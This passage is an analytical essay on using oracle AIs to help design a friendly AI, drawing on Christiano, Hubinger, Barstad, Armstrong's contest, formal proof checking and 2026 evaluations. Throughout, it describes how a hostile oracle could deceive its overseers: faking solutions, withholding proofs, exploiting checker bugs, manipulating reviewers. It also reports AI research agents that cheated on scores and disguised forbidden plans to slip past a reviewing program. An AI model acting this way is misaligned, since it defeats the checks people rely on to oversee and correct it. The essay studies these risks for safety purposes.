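People may also use an oracle's answers differently over time. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a LessWrong thread, participants proposed goals for an AI and others described how each would go wrong. One proposal was an oracle whose only goal is to give correct yes-or-no answers to formal questions. In one reply, the oracle does excellent work for years, and people come to trust it so much that they ask looser questions, such as how to maximise human utility. Nobody notices a mistake in the definition of utility. The oracle recommends rewiring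 everyone's brain for constant happiness, and most people agree because it has always been right before. People are likely to treat a good record on narrow questions as strong evidence that an oracle will answer broad ones correctly, although it is weak evidence.

### Building an agent from yes-or-no answers

In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Paul Christiano proposed a way people might turn a box that answers yes-or-no questions into an AI that acts on its own and does what its user wants.

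Christiano assumes that the box never does predictably worse than some reference human, meaning that nobody can name a set of questions on which they would expect the human to guess right more often. He also assumes that the box's language can express at least as much as mathematical notation. The least helpful box that satisfies both assumptions takes in a mathematical statement and returns the probability that it is true.

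The AI built around this box makes one binary decision at a time. Before each decision, it queries the box about which option its user would consider best after thinking about the situation for a very long time, then chooses the more probable answer. Since the box may handle only mathematical questions, Christiano translates the question into mathematics in three stages.

1. People define the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They supply examples of what the user did in various situations, along with an exact rule for learning a model from such examples. The rule may be far too slow to run, because it only has to define the user, not find a usable model.
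2. They define a simple virtual environment in which the user can think. The process may be enormously long. The imagined user might grow smarter, simulate a whole civilisation, develop new sciences and study each option's consequences in detail.
3. The user finally outputs 0 or 1. For the sake of analysis, Christiano assumes that the user gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks at random so that the difference between the two options' probabilities equals the difference between their utilities.

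He then proves that this design makes the best possible use of the box. If some other AI, B, would get better results than this one, A, by the user's considered judgement, then B must also be better at answering the box's questions. The proof switches from A's decisions to B's one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two decisions and that A making both leads to a utility of 0.60. If B makes the first and A the second, the utility is 0.70, and if B makes both, it is 0.75. The gains are 0.10 and 0.05. By the rule for the user's choice, each gain is also how much more likely B's answer is than A's to match the user's. On a question picked at random from these two, B is therefore 7.5 percentage points more likely to be right, so anyone who could build B could have built a better box.

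The construction partly answers Yudkowsky. The box only has to estimate what a precisely defined process would output, so it doesn't have to know what "right" means. But people still have to capture human values in their definitions of the user and the environment. Christiano points out that nobody can ever run the deliberation, so nobody can test the definitions. The imagined user has experiences quite unlike ordinary life, and might decide that the world is a simulation and behave erratically. The builders also can't give the box training examples of the questions that matter, since nobody knows the answers.

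The first assumption doesn't guarantee the harmless failure Christiano expected, in which the system simply doesn't work. A human guessing the result of a million years of thought would do little better than chance on many questions, and the box only has to match the human. The assumption also permits a lie that nobody could have foreseen. The AI acts on a long series of answers with no person in between, so the small size of each answer gives little protection.

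### Asking for next year's research

Karl's plan in 2011 was to have a predictor write the Singularity Institute's future papers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out a version for language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of the documents that a data collector would find in the world. The user provides the beginning of a document, and the model predicts how it would continue. The user doesn't have to define friendliness, because the researchers whose papers the model predicts do so.

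The opening of a prompt matters a great deal because it affects what kind of document the model writes. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is what such an article would probably have said at the time. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction that announced a full solution but did not contain one.

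Asking for a paper from 2050 may not help, because the model may predict a present-day text with a false date. An earlier OpenAI model often judged newspaper excerpts fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on texts in date order, or labelling every training text with its true date and source, so that people can ask for a text from a particular site on a particular future day.

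If this works, it creates a more serious danger. Someone who saw an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 would have assumed that two people had played it. By 2022 the same game would almost certainly have come from a machine. In the same way, a predictor that has to explain a full solution to alignment may conclude that an AI wrote it, and the AI may be a hostile one that published a false solution to manipulate its readers. Let h be the probability, according to the predictor, that people produce the requested text, and a the probability that a hostile AI produces it. Ignoring other authors, the chance that the predictor imitates the hostile AI is

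a / (a + h).

Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to there being a hostile AI that would fake the text. If people have an even chance of writing the requested paper, the predictor will imitate the AI about 0.2% of the time. If people have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving alignment within the year, it will imitate the AI 99% of the time.

The predictor can be dangerous in this way without being superintelligent or having seen a text by a hostile AI. It only has to understand that such an AI might exist. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do, and nobody should follow that researcher's advice. They also point out that predicting the future is fairly safe but less necessary if hostile AI is unlikely to appear, whereas if it is likely to appear, the prediction will contain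 it.

They consider several ways to make the model less likely to predict text written by a hostile AI. People could describe a world where AI progress has stalled because a disaster destroyed the chip factories, or even one where alignment researchers carry on working after a nuclear war. But a hostile AI that already existed in secret could fake the evidence for those events, so no description can lower the predicted probability of a hostile AI below the predictor's estimate that one exists today. Uncertainty about other laboratories could make that estimate high. People could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any, but a hostile AI could still persuade humans to write what it wanted.

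Another option is to split the research into many short pieces and predict each one separately. People can't safely feed one result into the next prediction, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work than research that took the full year. The risk also adds up across separate predictions. If each independently has a one in a thousand chance of imitating a hostile AI, a thousand predictions will produce about one such imitation on average.

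The most practical suggestion is to ask for less, because asking a model for more than it can deliver raises the risk without improving the answer. People could write a series of requests, ordered from likely to unlikely, and stop when the answers no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful requests might safely obtain work as good as any conceivable group of humans could do, but nothing beyond that. They still consider such requests the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Work at that level could greatly help with designing a friendly AI, if humans are capable of solving the problem.

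### Only mathematics

An AI that doesn't know that people exist can't set out to manipulate them. One entry in *The Friendly AI Game* proposed putting an AI in a simulated world such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI would be certain that nothing exists outside the grid. Its goal would be to spell out the answer to a formal question at a specified place in the grid. People would run the simulation for many cycles, stop it, and read the answer.

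Other participants looked for faults. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer, and the AI might infer from the broken rule that a larger world exists. Someone suggested calculating every cell at least twice and halting if the results differ. Another participant thought the AI might create helpers who don't share its certainty about the grid, and that these helpers might discover the larger world and overthrow the AI.

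The challenger also made a more basic objection, that such an AI is just a theorem prover, so people might as well build an ordinary one. The proposer replied that an AI inside a simulated world could improve itself, but the challenger pointed out that a theorem prover can too, by writing a better prover and handing control to it. The proposer still preferred the simulated world because it gives "actions" and "goals" an exact meaning. AI systems that now prove hard theorems learned from a great deal of human writing, so the builders of this oracle would also give up a method that works.

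An oracle of this kind could search for short proofs or for a fast algorithm for a famous hard problem. It couldn't work out what humanity would want on reflection, how to make money, or how to translate a book into Finnish that a native speaker would accept. In friendly AI design, it could check whether a given program has a given mathematical property, but people would have to choose the property.

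People could include the missing information in the question, as Christiano's construction does by making the examples that define the user part of the mathematics. But the oracle can also learn about humans from those examples, so its ignorance protects people less as it becomes more able to help with human values.

### From an untrusted system to a trusted one

*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (Barstad, 2022), by a self-described hobbyist in AI alignment, starts from a much worse position. It assumes that people already have a superintelligent AI and have managed to contain it, but have no reason to trust it. They then ask it for things in an order that makes it as hard as possible for the AI to deceive them.

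Barstad ranks requests by how easily the AI could fake the result. If people ask for easily verified source code for an aligned AI, they will get something convincing whether the AI is honest or not. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is much harder to fake. People would begin with requests like that and also ask for small specialised programs they can understand and test. They would use those programs to check larger ones, and continue until they could check the parts of a complete aligned system.

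People can make faking harder by asking for a program that produces answers rather than asking for one answer. In Barstad's example, somebody who needs a physics simulation asks for a program that generates such simulations. They can inspect the program's code and test it on past experiments. They can also ask a separate copy of the AI for the simulation directly and check whether the two results agree, as long as neither copy has information about the other request.

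People questioning the AI can also limit how it expresses itself. An AI that looks for faults in a program might highlight suspicious lines without explaining them, or supply inputs that could cause problems. Barstad concedes that an input may itself be text, and that drawing attention to one place draws it away from others, which is how magicians mislead an audience.

*AGI-assisted Alignment*, Barstad's summary of the series, presents the approach as a contingency plan in case the first superintelligent AI arrives before anyone has solved alignment, and as an extra safeguard if someone has. Barstad doesn't have a detailed argument that it would work. The aim is to keep the total risk well below 50%. Taking such a risk would be an extraordinary gamble if people had any alternative.

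Agreement between copies is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a discussion of a similar scheme, a LessWrong commenter asked whether dishonest oracles might agree as well, since one lie may benefit them more than any other. A commenter on Barstad's post thought that finding the right specification, already among the biggest challenges in formal verification, would be especially hard to hand over to an unfriendly AI.

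### The question contest

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. *Contest* called for questions to put to a counterfactual or a low-bandwidth oracle, and Armstrong later required each entry to specify the length of the episode and how to calculate the score. The scoring requirement ruled out some natural suggestions. One participant wanted to ask for the best short advice on creating a powerful and friendly AI, but gave no way to score the advice by the end of the episode.

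Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai received $350 for the best questions for a counterfactual oracle. One was to predict the most popular posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, if nobody saw the oracle's answer. If the answer was erased, a program would later compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Dai noted that the oracle might write text that exploits flaws in this program. When someone else asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts, Dai suggested predicting posts on a private forum instead.

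Two entries shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth oracles. In Dai's, the oracle names the place where police would find evidence of the most serious crime in progress, and its reward depends on what they find. The other, by William_S, is more useful for designing a friendly AI. People take a plan for building an aligned AI and list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, and people draw another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both, judge which was more useful, and reward the oracle if its choice wins. The oracle only picks an item from a list, but one good choice might reveal a fatal flaw in the plan.

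Evan Hubinger won $50 for proposing a way to extend human judgement. After an erasure, a person answers the original question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program rewards the oracle for having predicted the person's answer. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could cheat by answering every question with an argument so convincing that the person repeats it word for word. It would then get a perfect score on every question that the person breaks into smaller ones.

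The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to cousin_it for pointing out a flaw that affects many of these ideas. Suppose that every week, people ask an oracle to predict the message they would want to send themselves from a week in the future. A message could then travel back from decades ahead through a chain of overlapping predictions. An unfriendly AI that arises at the far end could write the message and use it to bring about its own creation. Relying on oracles for work on friendly AI makes this worse, because the predictions describe a world where the oracle's help didn't arrive and an unfriendly AI is more likely. One participant suggested breaking the chain by pausing all use of oracles after every erasure, for as long as the prediction reaches ahead.

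An oracle can give harmful advice even when it must choose from a short list of answers. If an unfriendly AI is about to take over and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle may recommend a different action, because the unfriendly AI, once in control, could give the oracle the highest possible reward.

### Rewriting "design a friendly AI"

A research team could replace the request for a friendly AI design with a series of questions whose answers are progressively easier to score. It would first replace "friendly" with a written specification, which might require the AI to always halt when an authorised person orders it to. The team could then ask the oracle to make a forecast rather than invent something, choose between options rather than write a document, and find a fault in one component rather than give an opinion on the whole design.

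| Question | How the team scores it | What the team gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Design an AI that meets this specification, and prove that it does." | A program checks the proof | Everything people care about that the specification omits |
| "What design will our team have written a year from now, if nobody reads your answer?" | After an erasure, a program compares the forecast with the team's text | Ideas that the team would not have had, and protection from its mistakes |
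| "Which of these 32 possible flaws in our draft should we study for a month?" | Reviewers study the chosen flaw and a random one, then judge which was more important | New designs, and flaws that nobody listed |
| "Find an input that makes this component ignore an order to halt." | An isolated computer runs the input, and the oracle scores 1 if the component ignores the order and 0 if it halts | Any verdict on the rest of the design |

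The reviewers in the third row should not know which flaw the oracle chose, because the oracle's reputation may affect their judgement. A contest entry about ranking scientific experiments included the same precaution, keeping the oracle's ranking secret until experts had finished their own.

The last question meets all the criteria for a small request. It concerns one component, a computer can check the answer in seconds, and a wrong answer wastes one test run. Nobody has to read the input before the computer tries it. But if the oracle finds nothing, the component may be sound, the oracle may not be good enough, or it may have concealed a fault. People still have to invent the design, divide it into components, and decide that obeying an order to halt is worth testing.

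## Checking the answer

People can check some answers without trusting the source or knowing how it found them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. If every part of a friendly-AI design could be checked this way, people could safely accept a design even from a hostile oracle.

### Accepting a proof from a source nobody trusts

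A proof checker is a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, in which every step is written in an exact language. Each step must be an axiom (a starting assumption), a definition, or a consequence of earlier steps under one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the step B if earlier steps include both A and "A implies B". The checker rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. In Lean, a widely used system for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

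The checker does not take into account what the words in a proof refer to. Suppose a proof starts from the premises that every authorised order sets a stop flag to 1 and that the program halts whenever the flag reads 1, and concludes that every authorised order halts the program. The checker would accept the same argument if somebody replaced "order", "flag" and "halt" with nonsense words. Persuasive wording therefore can't affect the checker as it could a human reviewer, but the checker also can't detect a strange definition of "authorised order".

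A hostile oracle might look for a bug in the checker to exploit. People can make this much harder by checking the proof on an isolated computer, using two checkers written by separate teams. They must also check that the proof uses no extra axioms, because a single contradictory axiom would make anything provable. Software can list the axioms, but people still have to read the theorem statement and decide whether it means what they think it means. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, a program likewise verifies the submitted solutions, while people carefully review each new problem.

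Most technical work relies on software that gives less assurance. Computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica, are programs that solve equations and simplify formulas. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) calls them primitive oracles for mathematics and gives examples of their mistakes. One system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n = −1, where the correct answer is the natural logarithm of x. Other mistakes happen when a system simplifies an equation before solving it. For example, (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 has no solution, because the left side is undefined at x = 1, but a program that first cancels the common factor will report that x = 1.

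A mathematician would probably catch such a mistake in a short calculation, but not in the middle of a very long one. Sarma and Hay worry that a more capable AI could exploit these flaws to give its users wrong answers that are hard to verify. They suggest combining computer algebra with theorem provers, which check every step but are weak at simplifying formulas. In one example, the prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple together prove that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither could prove alone. Isabelle sets up the proof, and Maple expands (n + 1)⁵.

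It would be safest to build the algebra system inside the prover, so that the prover confirms every simplification, but that would mean redoing hundreds of person-years of programming. A proof checker for the combined system might be enough, because then nobody would have to trust the algebra program that found the result. An oracle could take the algebra program's place.

### What untrusted machines have already proved

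In 2017, writing a formal proof was often harder than doing the mathematics on paper, so engineers mostly reserved formal proofs for critical software and hardware. AI systems now write such proofs for major research problems.

One such problem concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The flat sides are called facets, and the diameter is the most edges you ever need to walk along to get from one corner to another. A cube has 6 facets in 3 dimensions, and its diameter is 3. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that a polytope with n facets in d dimensions never has a diameter greater than n − d. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape that exceeds the limit by about 5%. Mathematicians then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the diameter never exceeds some polynomial in n and d, perhaps one much larger than n − d.

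In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the conjecture. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an internal AI model's disproof, which shows that a polytope's diameter can grow faster than any polynomial.

Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, accepted the result without examining the argument, explaining in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a Lean certificate was reason enough to believe it. Nobody could have checked the disproof by inspecting an example, since the smallest polytope it constructs reportedly has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's instructions, its computing time or how much people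 had steered it. The proof's validity doesn't depend on these details, and people would want the same to be true of an oracle's answer.

Other AI results from 2026 needed different kinds of checking. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions have an inverse. The counterexample was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, so mathematicians could test it by direct calculation. Human review had a poor record on the conjecture. Well-known mathematicians had published proofs of it, each of which turned out to contain a subtle error, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

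In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument and shortened it. plby has published a formal version in Lean, in *Erdos90*.

Even with a formal proof, people have to check that the formal statement matches the claim. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release whose documentation lists twelve main theorems, so a reader can make this check by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. This works because mathematicians already agree on what words like "polytope" and "diameter" mean.

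### The provability oracle

The most cautious way to use such a prover is to hide the proof from everyone. Yudkowsky reaches this design in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, at the end of an imaginary conversation between Alice, who thinks that question-answering AI is safe, and Bob, who keeps finding problems with her suggestions. Alice proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, then using an AI that knows nothing about humans, then limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that even a few bits can steer people who trust the answer towards a worse future.

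Alice finally suggests that people choose a theorem in advance and ask the oracle for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms behind most mathematics. The proof goes straight to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless.

The single-bit output is better than an ordinary yes-or-no answer because an oracle can't produce a false 1 unless the verifier is faulty. It can still produce a misleading 0 by withholding a proof. If ten human designs all meet a specification, a hostile oracle could prove this for only the one it prefers. People would then have a design that meets the specification, but the oracle would have chosen it.

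Bob objects that researchers seldom know which theorem they need. When Alice gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, Bob asks how settling it would save the world. He says the box might have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but would have advanced the work at MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute, by perhaps a week or a month. Most of that work is thinking up theorems. If the oracle also suggests the theorems, along with a framework for building an AI, it again has a rich output channel and might hide a fatal trick in the framework.

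This objection is strong against using the provability oracle for early research, but weaker against using it for review. A team with a finished design and a written list of required properties knows what it wants to prove, and learning that a proof exists would be very useful. The AI-found results of 2026 make this use look practical, though they don't help the team write the list.

### Limiting the oracle's choice among valid answers

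People who want the oracle to produce a design, not just judge one of theirs, have to see its answer. A great many programs may satisfy the same specification, and a hostile oracle could pick one that also serves its own purposes. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) proposed a way to remove most of this choice.

The method requires a test that people can run themselves to tell whether an answer is good enough. Let S be the number of possible answers that pass the test, and D the number of those that are dangerous because they also serve a hidden aim. Fischer argues that D must be far smaller than S, because an answer that does a second difficult job as well is rare. People then add a random condition that each possible answer has a 1 in m chance of meeting. In practice, they randomly choose a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a number from 0 to m − 1, and accept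 only answers whose number is 0. If they choose it from a suitable family of functions, then

chance that any dangerous answer qualifies ≤ D/m

chance that no good-enough answer qualifies ≤ m/S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10²⁰ answers pass the test, 10⁸ of them are dangerous, and people set m at 10¹⁴. Each chance is then at most one in a million. About a million acceptable answers remain, and very probably no dangerous ones.

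Choosing m is difficult because nobody knows D or S. Fischer suggests estimating S from easier problems with known solutions. If the oracle returns nothing, people will be tempted to lower m and try again. An oracle that expects this can withhold its answer until m is low enough for a dangerous one to qualify. Comparing several oracles might reveal this strategy, unless they all use it. Fischer describes the method as a last resort and would much prefer that nobody built such an oracle.

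A commenter argued that an answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In the commenter's story, an oracle provides a plan to cure cancer that sets up several databases but never mentions changing their default passwords, though nothing in the plan serves a hidden aim. Intruders copy the oracle from one of the databases, and soon thousands of people are running it without restrictions. Fischer replied that ordinary precautions, such as keeping the oracle off the internet, can deal with accidents and human intruders, and that removing a superintelligent adversary from the list of threats would be extremely useful.

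Fischer also conceded that the method works only for goals where most good-enough answers are safe. That may be true of a program that has to sort a list correctly. But most AI designs that satisfy an incomplete specification of friendliness could be harmful, and one picked at random would probably be harmful.

### What theorem would say "friendly"?

A theorem about a program is easy to state, but it may not cover what the AI does outside the program. Suppose a 1 on input line 7 is the order to halt. An oracle could prove that a suitable program stops within 1,000 steps of receiving it, and Lean could check the proof. The AI would still satisfy the theorem if it cut the wire to line 7 or built a second machine without a line 7.

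The team could add the condition that the AI never reduces the chance of a supervisor's wish to stop it reaching line 7. The theorem would then have to describe wires, rooms and people as well as a program. It would still allow the AI to talk its supervisor out of wanting to stop it, because then there would be no wish to interfere with. To rule that out, the team would have to define the difference between informing a supervisor and manipulating one. All this work concerns a single property, and an AI can be willing to halt without being friendly.

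Two papers set out a general programme for proofs of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that building AI systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AI of general human-level ability. An untrusted AI can write both the program and its proof, they argued, because a simple checker can confirm the result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the approach and divided it into three parts:

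- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says.

The main objection is that nobody can prove the first two parts correct. A proof establishes what follows from a model, but only observation can show whether the model matches the world, and nothing in mathematics determines what people ought to find acceptable. Let ε be the chance of disaster that the proof allows within the model, w the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and s the chance that the specification permits a disaster. Then

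chance of disaster ≤ ε + w + s.

If ε is one in a million, w is 5% and s is 10%, the total is about 15%. A proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

The Hirsch result is a harmless example of a gap between a model and reality. The textbook simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, moves along the edges of a polytope, so the disproof rules out a version of it that is always fast. Huiberts still expects little practical effect, because real simplex software relies on rounding and other tricks that the textbook model leaves out.

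Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have several replies. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with models they know are imperfect, and use safety margins to allow for error. A world model can likewise include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can require the AI to be safe under every model that fits the evidence. While the AI is running, a monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simple backup system if they don't match. And people can start with narrow tasks, such as keeping a reactor's temperature below a limit, where the physics is well understood and the specification is short.

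These are good replies for a reactor controller, but they work less well for a friendly AI that acts throughout human society. If the verifier has to allow for every way people might plausibly react, it may approve only an AI that does nothing. A monitor helps only if the first serious mismatch leaves time to react. The oracle could help build the world model, and people could test that model against their records. But a hostile oracle could supply a model that fits every existing record and is wrong only about some situation the new AI will encounter later.

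Most of the visible progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on the verifier, since systems like those that settle famous conjectures with Lean proofs could also write proofs about software. Bengio, who contributed to the 2024 paper, has been working on something closer to the world model. His Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm instead of supplying a proof certificate.

Progress on another part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has been disappointing. They hoped researchers could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify. But this requires the kind of complete explanation that Anthropic's interpretability team found so difficult to obtain. Better provers help least with the specification, because somebody has to write the theorem down before a prover can be used.

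### Judging arguments without a checker

A friendly-AI project would also need answers that a program can't verify, such as an argument that a specification omits nothing important, or advice on which line of research to pursue. Somebody has to judge these answers, and a recent test shows that this is difficult even when nobody is trying to deceive the judges.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often a model prefers the same proposals for AI safety experiments as experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

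Baig and colleagues estimated a figure of 77% for human researchers. For each proposal, they picked a random score from a researcher who had not taken part in the same discussion, then checked how often the higher score went to the preferred proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These are unusually clear cases, and agreement was only 53% without the discussion and the selection for confidence.

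Both figures measure agreement. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better, so the researchers could all be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

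Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With such error rates, most of the oracle's designs that a reviewer approves could be unsound. Suppose that 1 design in 10 is sound, and that the reviewer judges both sound and unsound designs correctly 77% of the time. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 are sound and the reviewer approves 77 of them. The other 900 are unsound, and the reviewer approves 23% of those, or 207. Only 77 of the 284 approved designs, or about 27%, are sound. If the reviewer is right 60% of the time, that share falls to about 14%.

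| How often each reviewer is right | Approved designs that are sound, one reviewer | Approved designs that are sound, two independent reviewers who must both approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 14% | 20% |
| 77% | 27% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99.9% |

The second reviewer helps a great deal, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Reviewers with the same training and blind spots will tend to approve the same bad designs. For 99% of approved designs to be sound, a reviewer who still recognises 77% of the sound ones would have to approve fewer than one in a thousand unsound ones. A proof checker can be that strict about whether a design meets its specification, but the TASTE results give no evidence that people or current models can be that strict about whether the specification is right.

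### When results can replace judgement

AI systems do much better at research when somebody can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design machine-learning experiments. The model described each experiment, a separate AI programmer carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one high-end chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time on average.

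The advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. They point out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences rather than results, so the two tests measure different things. A model may be poor at predicting what researchers will like and still be good at finding out what works.

Some alignment research can give the same sort of feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to improve them. For all ten faults, the improvements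 carried over to new cases in a separate benchmark that the agents never saw.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% the released version reached after Anthropic's full training.

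An AI can cheat on the measurements used to check its answers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods proposed by AI agents. In most of these cases, the agent retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents copied the format of the test, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating. However, these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

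The team also tried to guard against side effects by rejecting any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the test had only 200 questions and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed, even though they lowered the models' scores at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues write that the test rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

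A friendly-AI project could use this kind of testing to look for faults it already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where mistakes in human judgement can let an AI's errors through. Working out whether a specification captures what people care about is research of that kind.

### Advisers who may be lying

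None of these tests includes an adviser that is more capable than its judges and tries to make them choose badly. Chess offers a safe way to create one. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle, both much stronger than the player they advise. The friendly kind is trained to help the player win, and the deceptive kind is trained to make the player lose. The player gets one at random, and knows the odds but not which kind it is.

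At first the player would also be an AI, so that all the programs could learn through millions of games. Humans could take its place later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggests, so that researchers could see whether the advice has any effect. They could vary the length of the messages, let the player ask questions, or have a friendly and a deceptive oracle argue in front of the player. They could also find how low the chance of a friendly oracle must be before the player does best to ignore all advice. A player who can still benefit from advice when that chance is 25% is in a better position than one who should stop listening once it falls below 40%.

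Deceiving the player is not easy. The deceptive oracle can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. If it gives good advice first to gain trust, the player might end up in such a strong position that they win despite the bad advice that follows.

A friendly oracle also has difficulties, because a deceptive oracle can say anything the friendly one can. The best move in a game often looks bizarre to a human, so a friendly oracle may do better to suggest a weaker move that the player can understand. If the same is true of AI design, accepting only designs they understand would protect people from some deception but also exclude some of the best designs.

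Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which the player should follow the advice blindly. A prize is behind one of N doors, and only the oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/N, while one who obeys the oracle wins if it is friendly. With ten doors, obeying is better than guessing even if the oracle has only a 15% chance of being friendly. The argument depends on every wrong door being equally bad, so it doesn't apply to a friendly-AI design, where a wrong design could be far worse than having none.

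Miller and colleagues proposed these experiments but reported no results, so it remains open how well a weaker player can learn to use such advice. Much may depend on this. The calculation about reviewers used a 23% approval rate for unsound designs, which came from proposals that nobody wrote to deceive. If a hostile oracle could make every unsound design look convincing, and the reviewer still approved 77% of the sound ones, then out of 1,000 designs, 100 of them sound, the reviewer would approve 77 sound ones and all 900 unsound ones. Only about 8% of the approved designs would be sound, compared with 10% before review.

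## From the answer to a running system

Even if a design passes every check, people still have to build it, and the oracle's output limits don't apply to what they build. A friendly AI would probably have network access, money and machines to control, because people want it to get things done. Limiting the oracle to text, images or audio therefore protects people only until the builders switch the new system on. By then, the builders must have followed the design they checked and finished before anyone else built an unsafe AI, and the oracle's owners must have kept it confined throughout.

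### Building what passed the check

A proof about a program applies only to that exact program. If an engineer changes one line so that it runs on different chips, the new version needs its own proof. The team can catch accidental changes with a fingerprint, a short number computed from a file. Changing any character in the file almost certainly changes the number. The team records the checked program's fingerprint and compares it with the installed copy's fingerprint before each start. The program also depends on a compiler, which translates it into machine instructions and can introduce errors, and on hardware, which can fail. Engineers know how to guard against both problems, but doing so takes extra resources.

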